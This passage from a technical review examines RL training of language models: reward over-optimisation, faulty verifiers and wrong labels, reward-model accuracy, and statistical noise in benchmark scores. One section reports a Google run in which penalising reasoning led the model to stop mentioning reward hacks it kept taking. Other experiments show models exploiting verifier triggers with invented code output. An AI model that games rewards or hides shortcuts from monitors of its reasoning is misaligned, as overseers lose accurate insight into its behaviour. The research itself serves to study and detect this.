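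In practice, a learned reward model is very unlikely to be wrong only by a constant, and the experiments above found a decline with several kinds of reward and several algorithms. The objection therefore gives little reason to trust a rising reward curve more. But the fact that a reward is imperfect doesn't by itself show that there is a peak, or where it lies. RLVR with an accurate verifier comes closest to the harmless case, because the proxy and the gold reward agree about which final answers are right.

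A model can also get worse without improving first. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. The reward was higher for responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer line at the end. With a higher limit, accuracy might have fallen much less.

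A second measure is a useful check on the reward only if it would show failures that the reward misses. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which stayed flat near zero. This was a poor check, because a model averages zero on this scale whether it guesses at random or never answers. The final test results imply that the true reward fell from about 0.10 to 0.03, which would be easy to miss, while accuracy fell by 43 points.

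### Shortcuts that the model no longer mentions

Gao and colleagues did not expect their formulas to hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the reward, and thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and sometimes discuss a shortcut in that reasoning before taking it. Developers can search the reasoning for signs of reward hacking, but this works only as long as training does not also reward or penalise the reasoning itself.

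*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally took the model's written reasoning into account. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

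If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them not mentioned. Someone who counted only the mentions would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the reward, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When a new algorithm seems to reduce reward hacking, a fall in the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning is evidence of better behaviour only if the reward had no access to that reasoning. Even then, the solutions themselves need to be checked.

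## What do errors in the reward do to a comparison of algorithms?

In RLVR the reward comes from a verifier, which can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Researchers combine the two error rates in a single number, J, which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate). J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

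*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with an answer key, mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

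A verifier's minor settings can matter as much as its type. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) concludes that a benchmark score depends on the verifier's configuration, which papers almost never report. If researchers score a new algorithm and its baseline with differently configured verifiers, the scores can differ even when the answers are equally good.

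### A model of learning from a faulty verifier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to GRPO. They assumed random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right and not on what it contains. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. On average a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is $J/\sigma$. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

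$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. Every other term is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards nothing, however unreliable the verifier. At zero it stays put, and below zero it grows until wrong answers take over.

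Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. On a question that the policy gets wrong half the time, the verifier accepts 60% of all answers, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.49 and $J/\sigma$ about 1.22. A perfect verifier would accept 50%, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $J/\sigma=2$. Learning therefore runs at about 61% of the error-free speed.

The slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. By the same equation, learning runs at 49% of the error-free speed when 10% of the policy's answers are wrong, and at 19% when 1% are. With a perfect verifier, GRPO's difficulty bias gives nearly solved questions extra weight because the standard deviation of their rewards is small. False negatives keep that standard deviation from shrinking as much, which reduces the extra weight.

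Errors therefore affect algorithms unequally. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so errors reduce its signal by the same factor, J, throughout training. On a question that the policy gets right 95% of the time, the division makes GRPO's update 4.6 times as large as Dr. GRPO's with a perfect verifier, but only 3.0 times as large with the faulty verifier in the example. These figures come from the equation, not from an experiment, but they show that the size of the difference between two algorithms can depend on the verifier.

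Rad and colleagues predict that, as long as J is positive, errors in the reward change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate"). This holds only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference policy. A lower J weakens the pull of the reward, so the policy ends up with more wrong answers however long it trains.

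### Random errors in coding tasks

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They used no KL penalty and randomly reversed the unit-test results at rates they chose. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
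|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the model predicted, and even a J slightly below zero destroyed the policy. The evidence for the claim about where training ends is weaker. The runs with errors had not caught up when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would have happened later. At an ordinary training length, a J of 0.7 lowered performance by 2.2 points. If a new method were trained with clean tests and its baseline with these faulty ones, a gap of that size could appear with no difference between the algorithms.

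At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper attributes this to the speed of convergence late in training, but its theory implies the opposite result, because late convergence is faster without false negatives and that setting scored lower. The main equation explains the result better when applied to the start of training. When 87% of answers are wrong, false positives add noise to most of the rewards and false negatives to only a few. The equation then gives learning that is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

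Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerated considerable error in the reward, using Qwen3-8B and a small set of basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of answers to a problem. With reversal rates of up to 20%, the score near the end of training was within 1 point of the error-free runs. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true difference could be larger than 1 point.

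Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens to a random fraction $f$ of groups, the average update is $1-2f$ times the correct one, so a rate of 20% reduces it to 60%. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, although the experiment with individual answers had only two runs.

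One possible reason for the difference is how the algorithms handle groups in which every answer is wrong. These groups produce no update if the verifier is perfect or if it reverses every reward in the group. But if it accepts one wrong answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.6. With a false positive rate of 10%, the verifier would accept some but not all of the answers in 57% of all-wrong groups. DAPO's filter removes only groups with identical rewards, so it would keep these misleading groups and add more when it refills the batch. On a set of hard questions, a verifier with false positives might therefore erase an advantage that DAPO has over GRPO when the verifier is accurate. This inference is based on how the filter works and would need an experiment to confirm it.

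### Labels that are wrong every time

A mistake in the answer key recurs whenever the question comes up, unlike random errors, which differ from one attempt to the next. Some earlier researchers had reported that models could learn even from an entirely wrong key, scoring within 5 points of models trained on clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the dataset behind that result. Its labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as wrong, but eight in a sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise a right answer written in a different form.

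Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They removed any label that a symbolic checker or a GPT-5 judge matched to one of these answers. They checked the judge's decisions by hand and revised its instructions until a fresh sample of 100 contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the cleaned-up wrong labels instead of correct ones, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its training reward was still 149% higher on average than with correct labels, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. The trained model beat the untrained one on single attempts but scored up to 6.1 points lower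 when both had several attempts. Smaller shares of wrong labels lowered scores less, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong.

Zhu and Kang then tested whether a better algorithm could make up for the errors. With half of the labels wrong, they compared plain GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO and DAPO.
- TIS (truncated importance sampling), which corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. Their version also included DAPO's changes.
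- PGFC (policy gradient with forward correction), which adjusts the rewards for a known error rate. They supplied it with the true rate.
- SAPO (soft adaptive policy optimization), which replaces the fixed clipping limits with adaptive ones.

None of the five modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. For this model, correcting the labels improved scores more than any of the changes to the algorithm did.

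This does not show that the algorithms are equally good. Zhu and Kang used each method's recommended settings without tuning them for this task, and all the maths results come from one base model. They also trained only plain GRPO on correct labels, so the comparison can't show whether the algorithms would perform differently without the labelling errors.

Real annotation mistakes lowered performance by a similar amount. In Text2SQL tasks, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found that 372 needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. PGFC did not consistently help here either.

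### Why some errors do more harm than others

Gupta and Joshi point out that the two papers with seemingly contradictory titles, "good enough" and "destructive", concern different errors, since random reversals are unlike wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Calculating J separately for each question suggests why this difference matters, although this is an inference and not a published result.

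Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the answer key contains that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is −0.5. Add an equal number of similar questions with correct labels, and the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones over the whole dataset, so J is +0.25. A verifier with random errors and the same overall J would slow learning on every question. The faulty key leaves half of the questions unaffected and trains the policy towards a wrong answer on the other half.

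If the answer key contains an answer that the policy never gives, all its answers get the same reward and J is zero for that question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels inactive, because they only waste data, and call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with each kind of wrong label. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 24.8% before training. With 90% of labels wrong, it was 36.2% after training with inactive labels and 21.7% with active ones. With 50% wrong, the scores were nearly equal, at 36.1% for inactive labels and 35.5% for active ones, so the distinction doesn't fully explain the effect of wrong labels.

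Questions also affect each other, because a policy that learns to reason better on correctly labelled questions will give more right answers to the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose on both groups early in training and then began to lag on the mislabelled one. In their analysis, the right answer to a mislabelled question gains on the wrong label, on average, as long as

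$$\gamma\,(1-\rho)\,G_c>\rho\,G_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of mislabelled questions, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the typical sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. The factor $\gamma$ measures how much learning carries over from one question to another. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, training can tolerate up to a third of the labels being wrong. The analysis assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label.

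A policy's earlier training probably affects how much errors in the reward harm it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% replaced, but Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once 50% were replaced. On maths, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. After further pretraining on maths and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model could learn with 70% of the labels wrong.

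Rahman and colleagues used active wrong labels, as Zhu and Kang did, so the kind of error can't explain why Rahman and colleagues' result sounds milder. It sounds milder partly because keeping a gain only means scoring above the untrained model, which a policy can do while falling well short of one trained on correct labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, even the model trained only on wrong labels improved on single attempts.

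Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so an algorithm's apparent tolerance of errors may depend considerably on its having been tested on Qwen.

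### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

J can also change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on sums with decimals, where every answer can be checked exactly, and built particular faults into the verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors only delayed this rise. A verifier that rejected correct answers written in a common format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

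False positives with a recognisable trigger were more harmful. One faulty verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% in the error-free run. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The outcome depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger and on whether responses containing it tended to be right or wrong.

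The initial error rate did not reliably predict the harm to training. Another verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving because all responses earned the same reward. Egashira and colleagues then changed the verifier to accept near misses on one side only. It made fewer errors at first, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

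Dr. GRPO and SAPO gave similar results, so the outcomes were not specific to one update formula. But when a policy can find a trigger by chance, luck may determine which algorithm looks better. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi with a language model as judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. If each run has a 50% chance of collapsing and two identical algorithms get one run each, exactly one of them will collapse half of the time.

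### Methods designed to cope with errors

An algorithm's advantage can depend heavily on the kind of error, as results for PGFC show. PGFC assumes that the verifier rejects right answers at a known rate regardless of the question, and developers can estimate that rate by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the work that introduced PGFC, it scored 31.2 against 20.4 for uncorrected training when the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. The gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points with ordinary verifiers, and it disappeared with Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, which depend on the question.

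Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement, replaces a label with the policy's own most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has stayed the same over several passes through the data. With inactive wrong labels, it beat plain GRPO by 8.8 points when half of the labels were wrong and by only 0.4 points when a tenth were. With active wrong labels, the gains were 6.4 and 5.8 points. The method changes the feedback but not GRPO's formula, so these gains are compatible with Zhu and Kang's finding that new formulas didn't help. Because the gains varied with the labels, a reader can't interpret the size of such a gain without knowing how many labels were wrong and in what way.

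The baseline's settings also affect the comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe another correction method, whose developers found that random errors in the reward lowered the score of uncorrected training by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs left out the clipping that GRPO normally uses. In a short test, restoring it raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points, so part of the apparent need for the correction came from the missing clipping.

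### The accuracy of a reward model

In RLHF the errors come from a learned reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as people or some other gold standard. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training extremely slow. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy update also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the policy is likely to give.

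Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, so its accuracy is 100%. Another scores them at 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. The second model's scores have about 1,000 times the variance of the first's. In the theorem, the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about ten times as long with the perfectly accurate model.

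Developers often rescale a reward model's scores to a standard overall spread. This would solve the problem if the scores were equally close together on every prompt, but it doesn't help if the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

The ranking of two algorithms could therefore depend on the reward model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. In the example, its advantages for the best response would be 1.34 with the first reward model and 1.39 with the second, so the two updates would be similar in size. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be 0.015 and 0.5. A comparison on many prompts like the first might favour GRPO because Dr. GRPO would learn very little from them. But if the small differences in score were only noise, GRPO would amplify it, and Dr. GRPO might do better. This too is an inference from the formulas.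 Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held in experiments with both RLOO and GRPO, so reward variance still matters despite the division.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy being trained. A weak policy can learn a lot from a reward model that separates bad responses from good ones but not good ones from excellent ones. A strong policy rarely gives bad responses, so nearly all of its responses would get the same score. Razin and colleagues proved that different starting policies can need different reward models, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. In some of them, a proxy with a higher reward variance trained a better policy than the gold reward itself. This advantage may not last in a longer run, because a less accurate proxy is also easier to over-optimise.

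Accuracy is still informative when the differences are large. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Smaller differences are much less informative. A verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one on a fixed set of answers raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, yet it trained better policies. One reason is that such tests use a fixed set of responses, while the policy keeps producing new ones during training.

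Plesner and colleagues found that the scorer can have a large effect. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass, and kept the policy and the training problems the same. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is nearly 17 points. When Zhu and Kang compared five algorithms on faulty labels with plain GRPO on correct ones, the largest gap they found was less than half that size.

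## How much does a benchmark score move when the model has not changed?

Running a model twice on the same benchmark will probably give two different scores, because the model samples its tokens at random and can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Changing the sampling settings, prompt or hardware can also change the score. On a benchmark of 30 questions, these effects can be larger than the gains many papers report.

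*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how evaluation settings change the scores of nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH500 (500 questions). Two of the settings varied, temperature and top-p, control sampling. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

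| What they varied | Values | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | 20 seeds | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation software | Two packages | 4.5 points on AIME |
| Limit on response length | Several limits | Lower scores when the limit cut responses short |
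| Prompt | Three formats | Lower scores for instruction-tuned models without their usual template |

The paper gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviations in its results tables are mostly 2 to 9 points on AIME. The 5 to 15 point range makes more sense as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, that gap would typically be about 15.

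For temperature, top-p and hardware, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared averages, usually of ten runs on AIME. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 3.5 points through chance alone, and those of eleven by about 5. Each figure in the table is also the largest among several models. Chance may explain much of the 8 points for top-p and for hardware, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 15 points for temperature.

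The software comparison is even weaker because it used only three runs per model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both packages, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Packages differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers, but the 4.5-point gap could also be due to chance.

Length limits and prompts can systematically favour one method. If a new algorithm teaches a model to write shorter responses, a low limit will cut off fewer of them, and the model will appear to reason better. Prompt templates can raise some models' scores and lower others'. Instruction-tuned models did best with a maths prompt in their usual template, whereas Liu and colleagues' untrained Qwen model did far better with the bare question.

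Published evaluations vary in most of these respects. LIMR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, was tested on AIME with four attempts per question, a temperature of 0.4 and a limit of 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek used 64 attempts, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for its distilled models. Copying a baseline score from another paper brings such differences into the comparison.

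### The standard error of a score

The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from its true value by chance. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, with one attempt at each, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for 30 AIME questions at 30% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/30}=0.084$, or 8.4 points. For 500 MATH questions at 80%, it is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}=0.018$, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the AIME score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 14% to 46%, though this interval is only approximate for so few questions.

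The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single score. Two models scoring near 30% on AIME would have to differ by about 23 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two models scoring near 80% on MATH500 would have to differ by 5 points.

These standard errors combine two kinds of chance. One is sampling noise, which comes from the model's random choices as it answers. The other is the luck of which questions the benchmark contains, since another 30 equally suitable questions might have suited the model better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

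$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much this chance varies between questions. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a question, and $K$ is the number of attempts per question. More attempts reduce the sampling noise but do not change $\mathrm{Var}(x)$.

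In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the simple formula, a single run has a standard error of 8.3 points. Sampling noise contributes 4.8 points, and the choice of questions contributes $\sqrt{8.3^2-4.8^2}\approx6.7$ points. Averaging ten runs reduces the sampling noise to 1.5 points but the total standard error only to 6.9, and more runs cannot bring it below 6.7.

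Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which is enough to measure fairly precisely how well a model does on those 30 questions. Anyone claiming that the model has become better at mathematics must also allow for the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that never change their answers to 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but the choice of questions could easily produce a 2-point lead.

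### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the luck cancels. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference between the models on each question and then averaging the differences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores on a question, the variance of the difference is

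$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the difference more precise than two separate scores would suggest. Wang worked out the effect for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt per question | 11 points |
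| Separate scores, many attempts averaged | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one attempt per question | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, many attempts averaged | 2–4 points |

The combination works much better than either method alone because pairing removes the difficulty that the models share and averaging removes the sampling noise.

Comparisons of reinforcement learning algorithms should benefit even more from pairing, since both policies usually start from the same model and keep many of its strengths and weaknesses. Wang tested two training runs that began from one checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from sampling. With one attempt per task, the paired gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised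 the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

A paired comparison needs the results for each question, so it is impossible when a paper gives only an overall score for its baseline. Pairing also can't make up for a test that is much too small. Miller calculated that detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 970 questions, even with no sampling noise. This assumes that difficulty is spread evenly and that the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. On similar assumptions, ten attempts at each of 198 questions can detect a difference of 7.5 points, compared with 13.2 points for one attempt. The same formula gives about 19 points for ten attempts at each of 30 questions. The scores of two policies with the same starting point would probably be more closely correlated, which would make smaller differences detectable.

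A benchmark can also have fewer independent questions than its size suggests. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual maths test, are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language is likely to fail it in others. When Miller allowed for this correlation, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### Testing released models again

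Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested released models on the same software and the same type of hardware, with sampling settings and prompts suited to each model. They ran AIME and AMC ten times and the other benchmarks three times. The table below gives some results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and for models that other developers made from it with reinforcement learning. The figures are average accuracy in percent, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs.

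| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 54.9 ± 0.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
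| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. They found no significant gain for the Open-RS models or STILL-3, and modest gains for II-Thought and FastCuRL that did not carry over significantly from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. Two models called L1 did not improve either, but their developers had trained them mainly to give shorter responses.

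The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, including AIME. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored between 0.2 and 2.6 points above the starting model on AIME 2024. The 95% interval for Open-RS1's gain, counting only sampling noise, runs from about −5 to +5 points. A gain of 10 points is therefore very unlikely on these questions, but the retest could easily have missed a real gain of 3 points.

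The verdicts on FastCuRL and STILL-3 are less certain. The ± figures describe single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise, so two models can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap. Counting only sampling noise, FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is 2.3 standard errors, and STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6. With so many models and benchmarks, a few gains this large could arise by chance. However, FastCuRL also scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on MATH500, OlympiadBench and AMC, so the results do not clearly separate the two.

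Reinforcement learning produced larger gains on base models, which had had no post-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH500, and three models trained from it with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning was still the better method, but on AIME 2024 the instruction-tuned model scored only 15.7%. Two models trained with reinforcement learning did better on that test: LIMR scored 30.7%, and Oat-Zero, from Liu and colleagues, scored 28.0%.

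Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, was the main exception. It scored 83.9% on MATH500, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3%. The paper says that Open Reasoner Zero scored higher on every benchmark, but the results table shows it scoring lower on one of the six, Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%).

Some gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on the following year's questions. LIMR scored 10.0 points above its base model on AIME 2024 and 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero's gain shrank from 7.3 points to 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. But the base model, which had no reinforcement learning, also dropped from 20.7% to 8.7%. The newer questions may have been harder, or the older ones may have leaked into its pretraining data. Small improvements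 are also hard to measure when a model solves fewer than three questions in 30.

Models fine-tuned on worked reasoning held up better. OpenThinker beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. But it had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so its success doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning when both learn from the same information.

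These results cover only mathematics and models from early 2025, and the models trained with reinforcement learning had at most 7 billion parameters. They are good evidence that several published gains were too large, but they provide little evidence about how much reinforcement learning can improve larger models or performance on other kinds of task.

### Randomness at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to reduce sampling noise. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly becomes a certain success, and a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. The model's chances of success then vary more between questions, so the score depends more on which questions were chosen. In Miller's example, the variance from the choice of questions triples.

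Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations. This was no steadier than ordinary random sampling, for which Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points with the same model.

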